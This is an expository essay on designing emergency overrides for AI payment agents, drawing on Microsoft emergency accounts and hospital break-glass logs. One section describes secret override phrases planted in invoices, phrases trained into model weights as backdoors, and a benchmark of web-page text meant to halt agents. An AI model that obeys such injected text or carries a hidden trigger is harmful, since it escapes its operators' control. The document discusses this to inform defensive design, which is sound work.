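An alarm on every use stops an attacker from using the override quietly. It should go to several people at once, including at least one who can't use the override, and nobody who can use the override should be able to silence it. The intruders in the Greek case turned off the alarm along with the log. To guard against this, the gateway can send a short signal every minute to the separate monitoring computer, which can raise the alarm if the signals stop.

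The alarm covers only the paths the company knows about. Engineers often leave test commands, old maintenance accounts and unused features in software, and any of these may bypass the gateway. The company should list every way to stop, unlock or restart the agents and delete whatever it doesn't need, as Vodafone should have done with its unused wiretap program. An auditor should be able to read the full design, because a sound override remains safe when everything except the private keys is public.

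The company can also add the check that Vodafone lacked. Every few minutes, the monitoring computer compares the unlocks in force at the gateway with the signed requests in its own log. An unlock with no matching request means somebody has found another way in.

### Microsoft's emergency accounts

Many companies already have a powerful override in their cloud accounts. Microsoft Entra manages who can sign in to a company's systems, and an administrator can lock everyone out of it by mistake. In one of Microsoft's examples, every administrator needs approval to activate their powers, but only administrators whose powers are inactive could approve the request. Microsoft therefore advises organisations to create at least two emergency accounts.

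Microsoft's current guidance gives emergency accounts the Global Administrator role, which carries very broad powers. The accounts must not depend on any outside sign-in system. Staff sign in with a physical passkey or a digital certificate. This method must differ from the one administrators normally use, so that one failure doesn't disable both. The keys stay in fireproof safes in separate places, and staff use them only on a designated secure computer. Every sign-in triggers an alert, and a team reviews each use. Organisations should also check the accounts at least every 90 days.

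The table compares this setup with the payment company's two overrides.

| Setting | Microsoft's emergency account | The company's stop | The company's full unlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Nearly everything | Close the gateway and freeze the queue | Correct named suppliers' bank details |
| Lifetime | Permanent | As long as the clerk has the job | Thirty minutes |
| Who acts | Anyone authorised to open the safe | Any clerk | Any two of five approvers |
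| Where the key is | A fireproof safe | With the clerk | With each approver |
| Alarm | Every sign-in | Every press | Every unlock and every change |

Microsoft's account breaks two of the rules above. Its powers are broad because nobody can predict what will need repair after a lockout, and its credentials never expire because one that expired unnoticed would be useless in an emergency. Strong physical protection and the alarm have to make up for these exceptions. These protections matter more because organisations must also exempt the accounts from rules that could block a sign-in.

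Microsoft's advice isn't fully consistent. Its workshop guide, *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts*, recommends letting at least one account sign in without a second factor, while its main guidance recommends methods that satisfy Microsoft's requirement for one. A company should follow the main guidance, since a password that works alone is easier to steal. The workshop guide also usefully advises that nobody should be able to open the safe alone.

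A shared emergency account is simpler to manage than individual ones, but the log may not show who used it. Microsoft allows individual accounts as an alternative because they promote accountability and can be used from remote locations.

The payment company will probably need such an account to repair its sign-in system, but the account should not let anyone bypass the gateway. If the gateway took its list of approvers from Microsoft Entra, whoever opened the safe could add two false approvers and unlock every supplier's record. The gateway should keep its own list and require two existing approvers to approve any change to it.

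### Overrides made of text

A secret phrase is a much simpler override, and a tempting one for designers of agents built on language models. The company could write in the agent's standing instructions that anyone who gives the phrase may change bank details. This would take a minute to set up and need no gateway.

The model can't tell who wrote the override phrase. It receives its instructions, the clerk's messages and the contents of invoices as text, so a supplier who learns the phrase could print it on an invoice. The phrase is also hard to keep secret because it is in the agent's instructions and enters the conversation logs the first time someone uses it. Someone may also persuade the model to repeat it. A signed command avoids these problems because a separate program checks it and a recorded copy soon stops working.

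Training the phrase into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, is worse. The model behaves normally until it sees the phrase, then drops its safeguards without any check on the user's authority, which makes the phrase a backdoor in the strict sense. Every copy of the model has the same weakness. The company can remove a stolen key from the gateway's list in minutes, but it would have to retrain or replace the model to remove a phrase. An auditor who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to find it by testing.

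A phrase that only stops the agent would do less harm, but it works only if the model obeys. Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested how often models do. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, gives web-browsing agents 550 harmful tasks, such as collecting personal data. The second page each agent visits contains text meant to stop it. A later version of the study compared four kinds of text on several models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.3.

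The best text halted an average of 47% of the agents that hadn't already refused the task, and 98% in one arrangement. But results varied widely between models, and when an agent's operator had told it in advance to ignore such text, the best method's success rate fell to about 16%. These figures are upper limits, because every agent in the test saw the text. Each figure also comes from a single run, and newer models may react differently.

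The text also stopped harmless agents. GPT-5.2 agents completed 79% of a set of legitimate tasks without any such text. They completed 22% with the most selective of the effective texts and less than 1% with a direct command to stop. Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody yet has a text that stops only malicious agents.

Such text is still useful to someone who doesn't control the agent. A website owner can't revoke a stranger's credentials, so a method that works half the time is better than nothing. The owner can limit disruption by placing the text only on sensitive pages, such as account settings.

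The finding is mostly a warning for the payment company, which has a reliable stop at the gateway. A saboteur could put similar text into an invoice and halt the agents without pressing the button. To prevent this, a separate program can extract the amount, account number and due date from each invoice and pass only those to the agents. The monitoring computer should raise an alarm if payments drop sharply and nobody has pressed the button.

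### Replacing keys and algorithms

Digital signatures can become less secure over time as people find weaknesses in the mathematics behind them. Researchers might announce a flaw in widely used cryptography but withhold the details, including which algorithms it affects, to keep criminals from exploiting it.

The payment company can't tell from this whether its signatures are affected. If they are, the expiry time and the one-time number won't help, because someone who can forge a signature can write a new command with a new number. The company needs to be able to replace both the keys and the algorithm, preferably within hours and without rebuilding the gateway. Some physical keys can't accept a new algorithm, so the company should check before buying them.

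During the changeover, each command can carry two signatures, one from the old algorithm and one from the new. The gateway should require both for an unlock, so that a forger has to break two algorithms. It should accept either one for a stop, because if one algorithm fails, a forged stop costs the company $15,000, while wrongly rejecting a real one costs $20,000 a minute.

The gateway's settings must determine which algorithms it accepts. If a command could specify the algorithm, an attacker would specify a broken one. For the same reason, the company should delete an old algorithm from the gateway once the changeover is complete.

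Replacing the keys is a powerful override, since whoever controls the list of keys controls everything else. It should require two approvers and set off an alarm. New unlock keys should start working only after a day, so that the other approvers have time to object. Removing a stolen key should take effect immediately.

### When the control channel fails

An attacker who can't forge a command may still be able to cut the connection that carries it. The designer has to decide in advance whether the agents then halt or carry on.

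The payment credential expires unless a control program renews it every 60 seconds, so the agents halt by default if the connection is lost. This protects the company from a thief who cuts the connection to prevent anyone from stopping a theft. But it also lets a saboteur stop payments by blocking the renewals, which has the same effect as pressing the override button. Letting the agents continue without renewals would prevent this sabotage but give a thief more time to steal.

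If connections failed only by accident, letting the agents continue would seem cheaper than halting them. Suppose the connection fails for ten minutes and halting the agents costs $5,000. Letting them continue costs nothing if they are working properly and $200,000 if they are paying the wrong accounts. Halting is worthwhile only if the agents are faulty in more than one in 40 connection failures. With four emergencies a year, a connection failure would coincide with an emergency by chance far less often than that.

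Misdirected payments and a lost connection may not coincide by chance. One network fault can scramble the bank details and break the connection, and a thief will cut the connection just when the agents are paying the wrong account. An agent that can move money should therefore halt by default when it loses the connection, unless the company can keep the possible loss small in some other way.

One way is to let the gateway keep making some payments while the connection is down. It pays only suppliers whose account numbers match its own stored copy of earlier payments, up to a total of $200,000 a day. In the faulty import, every account number had changed, so the gateway would pay nobody. A thief who cut the connection couldn't redirect a payment either. A saboteur could delay payments to new suppliers, but most of the others would still get their money until the gateway reached the limit.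 The limit has to cover the whole day, or an attacker could reset it by cutting the connection repeatedly.

A second connection makes both kinds of attack harder. For devices that staff use to sign in to emergency accounts, Microsoft recommends two network paths that don't share a cause of failure, such as the building's wireless network and a mobile network. The clerk's stop could use both networks, with the gateway acting on whichever command arrives first. Two cables in the same duct would be much less useful, since one digger could cut both.

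Agents that block cyberattacks should keep applying their existing rules when they lose their connection, while a second channel alerts an operator. If they shut down by default, an intruder could disable them by cutting the connection.

Unlocks and restarts should never happen by default. If the connection fails while the clerk is correcting bank details, the records should lock again when the thirty minutes run out, even if nobody can send the command to lock them. If somebody has already pressed the stop, the gateway should stay closed when the connection returns. Otherwise an attacker could cancel a stop by unplugging a cable and plugging it back in.

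## Keeping the override from becoming routine

Signed commands and short-lived keys keep outsiders from using the override, but they don't stop clerks with valid keys from using it all day. Approvers who see ten requests in a morning stop reading them, and a dishonest request no longer stands out. Hospitals had this problem long before AI agents existed, and some counted how often staff used their overrides.

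### An exception for one record view in six

Staff in Norwegian hospitals can bypass the access rules for records through either a general exception with a list of reasons or a separate emergency route, and they use one much more than the other.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the logs of a hospital system that relied heavily on exceptions. It found the exceptions "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". The log was so large, and so many of the reasons given were ready-made or uninformative, that nobody could realistically search it for misuse.

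Lillian Røstad returned to the subject in a doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*. According to Hystad's summary of its figures, staff at eight hospitals in central Norway used the general exception 54,096 times in one month, or for 17% of all record views, and the emergency route 67 times.

Hystad also says those 67 uses were 0.07% of record views, which doesn't match the other figures. If 54,096 is 17% of the total, the total is about 318,000, and 67 is 0.02% of that. The percentage may be a mistake, but the two counts alone show that the general exception was used about 800 times as often as the emergency route.

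The emergency route probably stayed rare because it was more trouble to use. Hystad lists the usual safeguards: staff have to give a reason, retype their password, repeat the process for each part of the record, and finish within a time limit. Anyone with an easier route will take it. One advantage is that 67 emergency cases a month across eight hospitals are few enough for someone to look at each one. According to Hystad, the Norwegian health sector's code of conduct requires hospitals to follow up every emergency access as a departure from the rules. But because staff mostly take the easier route, tens of thousands of other overrides go to a log that hardly anyone reads.

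A project at Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, studied how staff chose their reasons. The general exception accounted for about 15% of all the documents they opened. Of the people who used it most, a third did not consciously choose a reason from the list. The 17 heavy users interviewed were split about evenly between calling the exception irritating and saying that one gets used to it. The second answer is more worrying, because a doctor who is used to the screen clicks through it and fills the log with meaningless reasons, while an irritated doctor may complain until someone fixes the rule.

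### Why ordinary work needs exceptions

Most of these overrides probably had a good reason. Hospitals tend to assign access by department, but a patient may arrive with one diagnosis, get a second after some tests, and go back and forth between departments while doctors work out what is wrong. Each move can bring in a doctor who lacks access under the rules.

Involving staff in writing the rules may not be enough to keep the override from becoming routine. In *Access Control Hygiene and the Empathy Gap in Medical IT*, Wang, Smith and Gettinger asked 164 employees of a teaching hospital 13 questions about who should be allowed to do what in an imaginary record system. They randomly assigned 86 people to answer in the abstract, as if writing a policy. The other 78 answered the same questions while imagining themselves in the situation.

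The people judging in the abstract were stricter on seven of the 13 questions, and there was no significant difference on four. The people in the situation were stricter on the remaining two, both about giving access to non-medical staff. So sensible employees can write rules that similar employees will find unreasonable on a busy shift. The participants were volunteers answering hypothetical questions, and nobody measured whether they would have broken a rule. Still, the result suggests that a company should test a draft rule on actual cases before adopting it.

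### Genetic reports in Porto

A hospital in Porto let eleven doctors see genetic reports and made everyone else break the glass. *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses* (Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, 2013) compares the hospital's records from before and after it introduced the break-the-glass warning.

Unauthorised staff opened genetic reports 842 times from November 2007 to April 2009, when there was no warning. From May 2009 to the end of 2012, when there was one, they made 5,608 attempts, going ahead after the warning in 3,071 cases (55%) and giving up in 2,537 (45%).

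Attempts by all staff rose from about 55 a month to 144, but no faster than the number of stored genetic reports, which rose from 2,875 to 7,774 over the same two periods. Completed views by unauthorised staff fell from about 16 a month for every 1,000 reports to about 9. This comparison is rough, because the number of reports kept growing within each period and no second hospital served as a control. It's still a better guide than the raw count of attempts, from which a manager would have concluded that snooping had more than doubled.

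The reasons staff gave were as uninformative as the Norwegian ones. They chose urgency for 40% of their overrides and "I belong or should belong to the authorised group" for 27%. The three heaviest users hardly varied their answers.

| User | Attempts | Went ahead | Gave up | Usual reason | Times given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 236 | 137 | 99 | Urgency | 134 |
| B | 259 | 131 | 128 | Belongs, or should belong, to the group | 131 |
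| C | 167 | 126 | 41 | Had asked for the patient's test | 124 |

User C's reason is the only one a reviewer could check, since the hospital presumably knows who ordered each test. Other staff often gave it too. In just over half of the reasons that people typed themselves, they said they were treating the patient and had requested the test. A rule letting doctors read the results of tests they had ordered would have made those overrides unnecessary.

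The hospital wasn't free to write that rule, however, because Portuguese law limits access to genetic information to a predefined group whose specialty is directly related to genetics. Only about one attempt in eleven came from someone on the list of authorised users. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the list may be out of date and that the law may not match how doctors work.

### What an abandoned attempt means

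The log can't show how many of the 2,537 abandoned attempts were snooping that the warning prevented, because an attempt abandoned by a nosy colleague looks the same as one abandoned by a nervous doctor. Some were surely snooping. In Andresen and Aasland's survey of Norwegian health workers, 17.6% admitted that they had at least once read a patient's record without a professional reason. But the survey also found honest staff who had left a record closed because they feared the log.

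Many of the abandoned attempts may have been neither. In 93% of them, the user closed the browser window instead of pressing the button marked "I don't want to see this report". Ferreira and colleagues wonder whether users took the warning for a mistake and started again, or believed that closing the window would leave no record. User B's figures suggest a mechanical cause, because it is hard to believe that the same warning changed one person's mind 128 times. If B often closed the window and then tried again, the log counted each of those visits as two attempts, one abandoned and one completed.

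When a clerk starts to unlock a supplier's bank details, sees the warning and backs out, the payment company can learn more by checking what happened next. If the usual approver makes the same change that afternoon, the clerk probably had a good reason and the warning only delayed the correction. If nobody makes the change, somebody should ask the clerk about it. The clerk may have opened the wrong record, but a person testing the limits of the unlock would leave the same trace. If the clerk tried again two minutes later, the company should count the two attempts as one.

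### A routine override that killed a patient

Some hospital overrides release drugs, which is more dangerous than opening a patient's record. Many wards keep drugs in computerised cabinets that normally dispense a drug only after a pharmacist has reviewed the doctor's order. A nurse can override the cabinet when waiting for the review would harm the patient.

In December 2017 a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center went to a cabinet for Versed, a sedative, to calm a patient before a scan. The nurse typed the first two letters of the brand name and found nothing, because the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. The nurse then used the override, typed the same two letters and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. The patient died, and a jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide in 2022.

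The nurse told the state nursing board that staff overrode the cabinets every day. That doesn't excuse missing the warning on the vial, but it helps explain why using the override gave the nurse no reason to pause. If nurses use an override only in a crisis, using it reminds them to slow down and check, but that effect is lost if they also use it to fetch ordinary supplies.

The override was also too broad. It replaced one patient's short list of drugs with a much longer one, on which the first letters of "Versed" led to a different drug. An override limited to the few drugs that nurses need within minutes would have been safer, however often they used it. The payment company can apply the same idea by making the clerk choose the supplier before unlocking anything, so that the unlock never opens a searchable list of every account.

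### Approving an agent's requests by reflex

The approval prompt is probably the most common unlock for AI agents. Coding agents such as Claude Code can ask the user for approval before running a command or changing a file. The user can usually approve the action once, approve all similar actions from then on, or switch to a mode that skips the prompts, which is a far larger unlock than any one approval.

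People can fall into approving everything because checking takes a lot of time and rarely catches anything, not because they are lazy. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and each takes 30 seconds to read properly, a user who reads them all needs more than eight hours to catch one harmful action. Always approving saves that time and is still right 999 times out of 1,000. After a few hundred harmless requests, most people will drift towards approving without reading, just as the Rikshospitalet staff stopped choosing their reasons.

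This would be even worse for the payment agents. If a clerk had to approve every payment, 40 requests would arrive each minute, leaving a second and a half for each. The company would have a record of human approval for every payment, but the clerk would have exercised almost no judgement. After the faulty import, the clerk would probably approve the first few hundred wrong payments along with everything else.

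The company should therefore ask the clerk only about payments that are unusual and hard to reverse, such as those to a new or altered account. If one invoice in 1,000 falls into this group, the clerk gets about 19 requests in an eight-hour day and can spend two minutes on each. The faulty import would then cause a sudden flood of requests, because it altered every supplier's account. If more than five requests arrive in a minute, the gateway should hold the payments and alert the clerk that something is wrong, because a person who receives 40 requests a minute will go back to approving them without reading.

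Each request also has to give the clerk facts to check. An agent built on a language model can write a fluent justification for almost anything, including a change that a fraudster has asked for in an invoice. Instead of this justification, the gateway should show the supplier's name, the old and new account numbers and the amount, all taken from the company's own records. A clerk can compare two account numbers in seconds, but would have to take the agent's explanation of an urgent correction on trust.

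The option to approve all similar actions needs care because it creates a permanent permission, usually when the user is most impatient. For example, a developer who allows an agent to delete temporary files may find months later that the permission covers a folder of customer data. Such permissions should cover a narrow action and expire when the task ends. If users keep granting the same one, someone who isn't in the middle of a task can decide whether to make it an ordinary rule.

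A mode that skips permission requests can be sensible if the agent can do little damage. An agent that drafts reports on a copy of the ledger doesn't need permission for each paragraph. The user may even supervise it better by watching the results and interrupting when something looks odd than by approving 200 steps without reading them. But interrupting helps only if there is time, and a payment may leave the queue in three minutes. Payments to unfamiliar accounts should therefore wait for the user's answer in every mode.

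### From 200 unlocks a month to 50

Finding out what staff use the override for, and changing the ordinary rules where they are wrong, is better than telling staff to use it less often, which doesn't remove the work that led them to use it. Røstad and Edsberg drew the same conclusion from their logs. The useless reasons made it impossible to look for misuse, but the informative ones showed which needs the normal rules should have covered. *Experience-based access management* turns this into a repeating cycle, in which an organisation uses its logs to find differences between the access people should have and the access its system enforces.

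Suppose the payment company's clerks use the unlock 200 times a month.

**Unlocks are more useful to report as a share of bank-detail changes.** The number 200 means little alone. If staff change bank details only 800 times a month, they use the unlock for a quarter of all changes. This share is useful because it compares the override with the ordinary procedure it replaces. The company could instead report unlocks as a share of the about 400,000 invoices the agents pay each month, but the result, 0.05%, would make the override sound negligible. A share also allows for growth. If the number of suppliers doubles, and bank-detail changes and unlocks double too, the share stays the same, as it roughly did in Porto.

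The company also needs to decide what counts as one unlock. A clerk who corrects 60 suppliers after a faulty import has dealt with one emergency. If the log shows only how many records were changed, that emergency can look like a month of routine overrides. Logging the incident and the number of suppliers separately avoids this.

**The company should group unlocks by cause.** The typed reasons won't be enough for this, since half of them may simply be "urgent". The company's own data are more reliable. For each unlock, the software can look up whether the supplier is new, whether the last payment bounced, who the usual approver was and whether that person was at work.

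*Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) proposes something similar for hospitals, where software would look for an explanation for each access so that people need to examine only the unexplained ones. The University of Michigan's health system recorded more than four million accesses in one week, too many to read. The payment company has only 200 unlocks, so a good way to start would be to sort them by hand, which could be done in an afternoon. An explanation doesn't prove innocence, though, because a dishonest clerk can steal from a supplier whose payment really did bounce.

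**Recurring legitimate causes should become ordinary permissions.** The company finds that 150 of the 200 unlocks concern new suppliers. The ordinary rule requires the finance manager to approve every change to bank details, and the software counts filling in a blank account number as a change. Clerks add about seven suppliers each working day and can't wait for the finance manager every time, so they use the unlock.

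The company could let a clerk enter the first account number for a new supplier if someone in the purchasing department confirms that the supplier exists and has checked the number by phone. This check is needed because inventing a supplier is an old way to steal from an employer. The first payment couldn't exceed $5,000. The permission would apply only while the account field is blank, so nobody could use it to redirect payments from an established supplier.

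This is still a two-person check, but the second person is now someone who knows the supplier and is usually at work. Before adopting the rule, the company should test it on the past three months of unlocks to see how many it covers and whether it would have allowed any that turned out to be improper. The test would also expose the problem that Wang and colleagues found, because the people writing the rule would have to consider what happened with real suppliers.

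Norwegian hospitals have tried the same remedy on a much larger scale. Since 2001 their national standard has called for access to patient records to be based on decisions about care. When a surgeon decides that a patient should return for a check-up in a year, that decision opens the record to whichever doctor does the check-up. The doctor doesn't need an exception, because the system already contains the reason for the visit.

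Hystad studied a hospital trust that introduced decision-based access in 2012 and found that staff still needed to use exceptions extensively, partly because the software couldn't fit the rules to everyone's work. Røstad also thought a better access model could reduce the need for exceptions but not remove it. The payment company's work is far more predictable than a hospital's, so it can probably rely on exceptions less, but it shouldn't expect to eliminate them.

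**Reviewing the remaining unlocks.** The supplier rule leaves 50 unlocks. A finance director who has ten hours a month to check them can spend twelve minutes on each instead of three, which is enough time to phone a supplier.

Suppose 30 of the 50 overrides happened on Friday afternoons, after the approver had gone home. These also have an honest, recurring cause, but permission to change bank details without a second person on Fridays would help a fraudster, so the company should put another approver on duty instead. Some of the remaining 20 will be real emergencies, and a few may have no good explanation. Those few would have been hard to spot in the log among the 180 harmless overrides.

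However, if a dishonest clerk had been inventing suppliers, those thefts would no longer appear in the override log under the new rule. They would pass as ordinary business, where nobody is looking for them. The finance director should therefore still check a few randomly chosen new suppliers each month.

Each unlock already ends after thirty minutes, and the new rules need an end date too, because permissions pile up easily and hardly anyone asks to lose one. In the survey at Oslo University Hospital, 51.9% of staff agreed at least slightly that they could see confidential information about patients for whom they had no responsibility. Hystad's trust had widened ordinary access partly so that staff would need fewer exceptions, which lowers the override count but also gives up some of the protection. The payment company could let the supplier rule lapse after six months unless someone shows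 from the log that clerks still need it.

Some exceptions are predictable but too risky to become ordinary permissions. Ardagna, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues call break-glass a "serious system weakness" and propose separate sets of rules for managing exceptions in health care. In the payment company, a supplier changing banks after a merger might be such an exception. The company can specify in advance which documents the clerk needs and who must approve the change, while still logging it as an exception.

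### Why a limit on unlocks would backfire

Allowing each clerk, say, five unlocks a month would reduce the 200 a manager sees, but a clerk who has used all five by the 20th would have to leave a real emergency alone, borrow a colleague's key or find some other way to get the supplier paid. Wang and colleagues describe organisations where shared passwords and sticky notes, which don't appear in the override log, had replaced the official access policy.

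So a falling count isn't always good news. In Porto, overrides with a typed reason fell by almost 60% in 2012 compared with the two previous years. Ferreira and colleagues could not tell why. Staff may have become more careful, switched to the ready-made reasons, or started getting the same information on paper or from another program. The payment company can investigate a fall by comparing the number of unlocks with the number of changes to bank details and the number of complaints from suppliers. If unlocks fall by half while the other two figures stay the same and no rule has changed, the clerks have probably found another route.

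Limits on what an unlock can do still make sense. Capping the payments that follow a one-person unlock, for example, restricts the damage without requiring anyone to pretend that an emergency hasn't happened.

### When the number of stops rises

When unlocks increase, the company should review its rules, because the increase usually means that the rules don't fit the work or that staff have stopped respecting them. It should check its agents when stops increase, since that usually means that something is wrong with the agents or that clerks think so.

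The stop should remain just as easy to use if stops become more frequent, even if most of the extra ones are false alarms. Suppose stops rise from four a year to twelve, and all eight extra ones are honest mistakes. At $5,000 each, they cost $40,000, which is what the company loses in two minutes when the agents pay the wrong accounts. Eight needless unlocks expose the company to a much larger loss, since one dishonest unlock could cost $5 million.

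Grouping the stops by cause is still useful. If clerks keep stopping the agents because the screen shows two suppliers with similar names, the company can fix the screen. If they keep stopping them for a real fault, the company should repair it and perhaps let the gateway stop payments automatically when it detects the same signs. An automatic stop is the equivalent of turning a common unlock into a permission, and it saves the ten minutes a clerk takes to notice the fault.

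A fall in stops deserves as much attention as a rise. The agents may have improved, or the clerks may have stopped using the button after too many false alarms and complaints from managers. To tell which, the company can compare the stops with the errors it discovers later. If suppliers keep reporting missing payments and nobody has pressed the button for three months, the clerks have stopped watching or no longer believe that pressing it is worth the trouble.

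Frequent stops do create one routine bypass, at the restart. After eleven false alarms, the two people who approve a restart will expect the twelfth to be false too. They may only glance at the sample of account numbers, or agree by phone without looking at it. If the twelfth alarm is real, their approval lets the agents go straight back to losing $20,000 a minute. The gateway can make careless approval harder by staying closed until each person has separately entered the last four digits of three randomly chosen account numbers from old invoices, and those digits match the current records.

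## Reviewing each use afterwards

When a clerk at the payment company unlocks a supplier's bank details, the finance director is supposed to check the change the next morning. If nobody checks, the unlock is just another permission with a warning screen. This happens easily, as it did in Australia, where one agency logs every emergency access to the national health record, so officials could compare the log with what clinics and pharmacies thought they had done.

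### Emergency access in Australia

About nine in ten Australians have a My Health Record, an online summary of their health information that clinics, pharmacies and hospitals can open. Patients can restrict access with a code. Staff may override the code if there is a serious threat to public health, or if somebody faces a serious threat to life or health and it isn't practical to get the patient's consent.

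Australia's national audit office, the ANAO, examined this function in 2019. Staff had used it 80 times in July 2018 and 205 times in March 2019. Only 8.2% of the uses involved a record with restrictions. In the rest, staff had declared an emergency when there was no restriction to override. The auditors concluded that staff needed more training. Staff did use the function on restricted records far more often than chance would predict, since patients had set a code on only about one record in a thousand.

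The Australian Digital Health Agency, which runs the system, had rated the privacy risk of emergency access as very high. After every use, it asked the organisation responsible for a written explanation. Some organisations never replied, and the agency had no documented procedure for assessing replies or following up on missing ones, so it couldn't tell whether those uses had been lawful. Some of the explanations it received pointed to possible breaches of the law, but neither the agency nor the organisations had reported any of them to the privacy regulator. The agency agreed to review its procedures.

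The regulator, the OAIC, later questioned 150 clinics and 150 pharmacies directly for *My Health Record Emergency Access* (2024). According to the agency's log, all of them had used the function in 2022. Of the 222 that answered when asked how often, 145 (65%) said they hadn't used it at all, and only 37 gave the right number.

Only 28% of respondents said they recorded each emergency access, and all but one of those sets of records appeared incomplete. Fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. Written policies were much more common, but almost half of the 89 organisations whose policy covered keeping such records kept none.

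Almost all respondents said they had never found any misuse, but so few had looked that this is weak evidence that misuse was rare. Sixteen had found actual or possible misuse. The law required them to tell both the agency and the regulator, but only six said they had told the agency and five the regulator. The regulator could verify three of those five reports. Many other uses were probably harmless but still wrong. For example, 65 respondents said staff used the emergency function when the patient had consented, and some staff had used it to open their own records.

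According to the OAIC's *Annual report of the Australian Information Commissioner's activities*, breach notifications about My Health Record fell from 39 to 18 in 2024–25. The notifications cover every kind of breach, and they could have fallen because staff behaved better or because fewer organisations checked.

The workload was too small to explain the lack of review. The 2024 assessment gives a national total of 6,557 emergency accesses in 2022, or about 546 a month. (It puts the combined share of clinics and pharmacies at 24%, but that is the share of pharmacies alone. Together, their 2,443 uses make up 37%.) At fifteen minutes each, reviewing all 6,557 would take about 1,640 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, which Australia could have afforded. In 2019 the agency already had the log and was writing the letters, but it had not decided what to do when a reply was missing or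 worrying.

Asking questions did have some effect. After the survey, some of the organisations went back over their emergency accesses and found possible misuse.

### How long reviews take

Hystad reports 54,096 general exceptions in Norwegian hospitals in one month. Reviewing them at two minutes each, barely enough time to read the names and the stated reason, would take about 1,800 hours, or a month's full-time work for eleven people. Reviewing the 67 emergency uses at fifteen minutes each would take about 17 hours, or two days' work for one person.

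*Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, a 2014 report by Norway's auditor general (Riksrevisjonen), examined four hospital trusts. All four had rules calling for systematic, unprompted checks of their access logs for snooping, but none carried them out. Most of the departments the auditors visited didn't know how to get the logs. One trust, in Bergen, did review its emergency accesses every month, which was feasible because they were logged separately.

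The University Hospital of North Norway carried out 45 log checks in three years. Over the same period it registered 22 breaches of its rules on patient records, dismissed two people and gave nine written warnings. The other three trusts had no overview of what followed the breaches they registered, so their managers couldn't have known whether the rules were being enforced.

Even a diligent reviewer would have had trouble with these logs. The box for the reason accepted any word or character, even a full stop. In two of the four trusts, staff had shared usernames and passwords, so the log could name the wrong person. At the North Norway hospital, one employee's use of the general exception also opened the patient's record to other staff for 24 hours. Their visits counted as ordinary access, so someone who reviewed only the exceptions would have missed them.

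For the payment company, the easiest problem to overlook is a change made by someone other than the person who used the override. If a clerk unlocks a supplier's record for thirty minutes and a colleague changes the account number in that time, the clerk's log entry alone won't look suspicious. The reviewer needs to see everything anyone did to the record while it was unlocked.

### Searching 7.3 million record views

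When a log is too long to read, software can pick out the entries that deserve attention. Oslo University Hospital tried this with about 7.3 million record views from the second half of 2011. Grimnes, who led the project, explains in *Mønstergjenkjenningsprosjektet ved Oslo universitetssykehus* that the hospital had been relying on three weak methods. Random checks found something only by luck. Complaints from patients who had seen their own logs rarely produced results. Checking the records of well-known people worked best, but didn't help the average patient.

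Random checks can easily miss improper views when they are rare. If 2,900 of the 7.3 million views were improper, a reviewer who checked 1,000 at random would have only about a one in three chance of finding even one.

The pilot's software scored each view by how unusual it was. The score rose if the patient was a colleague, if the employee's department rarely dealt with the patient's, or if the view was outside the treatment period. It fell if the employee then wrote something in the record, as someone treating the patient normally would. According to Hystad, 150 views scored especially high. The project team showed 33 to the heads of clinics, who followed up on 29 of them. Grimnes says that not all 29 were unauthorised, but the findings gave grounds for a written warning.

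The software learned what was normal from what staff actually did, so nobody had to write a rule for every legitimate view. Grimnes gives a hypothetical example in which a doctor for elderly patients opens a child's record. A fixed rule might flag this, but if children with a certain condition often need that doctor's expertise, the software would give the view a low score. But common misconduct also looks normal. If half a ward reads the records of admitted colleagues, each view becomes less unusual.

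The 29 cases show that the software could find views worth investigating, but not how many improper views it missed. To estimate that, somebody would have to check a random sample of views with low scores.

Stark, Gewald and colleagues (2018) later applied a similar idea to break-glass access itself in *Misuse of 'Break-the-Glass' Policies in Hospitals*. They sorted more than 60,000 real transactions at a large university medical centre into plausible and questionable ones. Their method needed little data and no examples already marked as misuse, so it suits hospitals that have never investigated their logs. Staff and outside experts checked the results by hand. The hospital's data protection officer now examines the questionable transactions instead of random samples.

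Norway was slow to follow up its pilot. The regional health authority, Helse Sør-Øst, decided only in February 2024 to build its own tool for statistical log analysis (*Regional handlingsplan for arbeidet med informasjonssikkerhet*, 2024). The trust that Hystad studied now has instructions for using such a tool (Hovind, *Loggføring av aktivitet og kontroll av logger*, 2025). Software scores every record view from the past 24 months, and a person examines the unusual ones. If a view still looks unusual, the employee's own clinic has to establish whether it was lawful. The clinic knows best why someone might have needed the record, but its managers may be reluctant to accuse a colleague.

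### What a prompt warning can do

A trial at a large American medical centre suggests that a quick, mild response can stop most repeat snooping. Between January and July 2018, the centre's monitoring system flagged 444 employees who had opened a patient's record without permission or any involvement in the patient's care. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports that 219 of them received an email that night saying that they had opened a record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email.

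Only 4 of the 219 warned employees (2%) did it again during the trial, compared with 90 of the 225 who received no warning (40%). The centre disciplined nobody until the trial was over, so actual punishment didn't cause the difference, though the email may well have made employees expect it.

The unwarned employees committed 326 further violations, 313 of them involving the same patient as before. They seem to have been following one person's case, perhaps a relative's or a colleague's, rather than browsing. Eighty-eight came within ten days of the employee's first violation, so a reviewer who read the log once a month would often have been too late to prevent them.

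There are reasons for caution about the result. Jiang and colleagues call the trial nonrandomized, yet they describe choosing the warned employees at random. Their methods section includes a sentence about hospitals' Medicaid costs that seems to belong to another study. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells monitoring software to hospitals. A warned employee could also have asked a colleague to open the record instead, which would have counted as the colleague's first violation. Even so, these problems don't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 2% and 40%.

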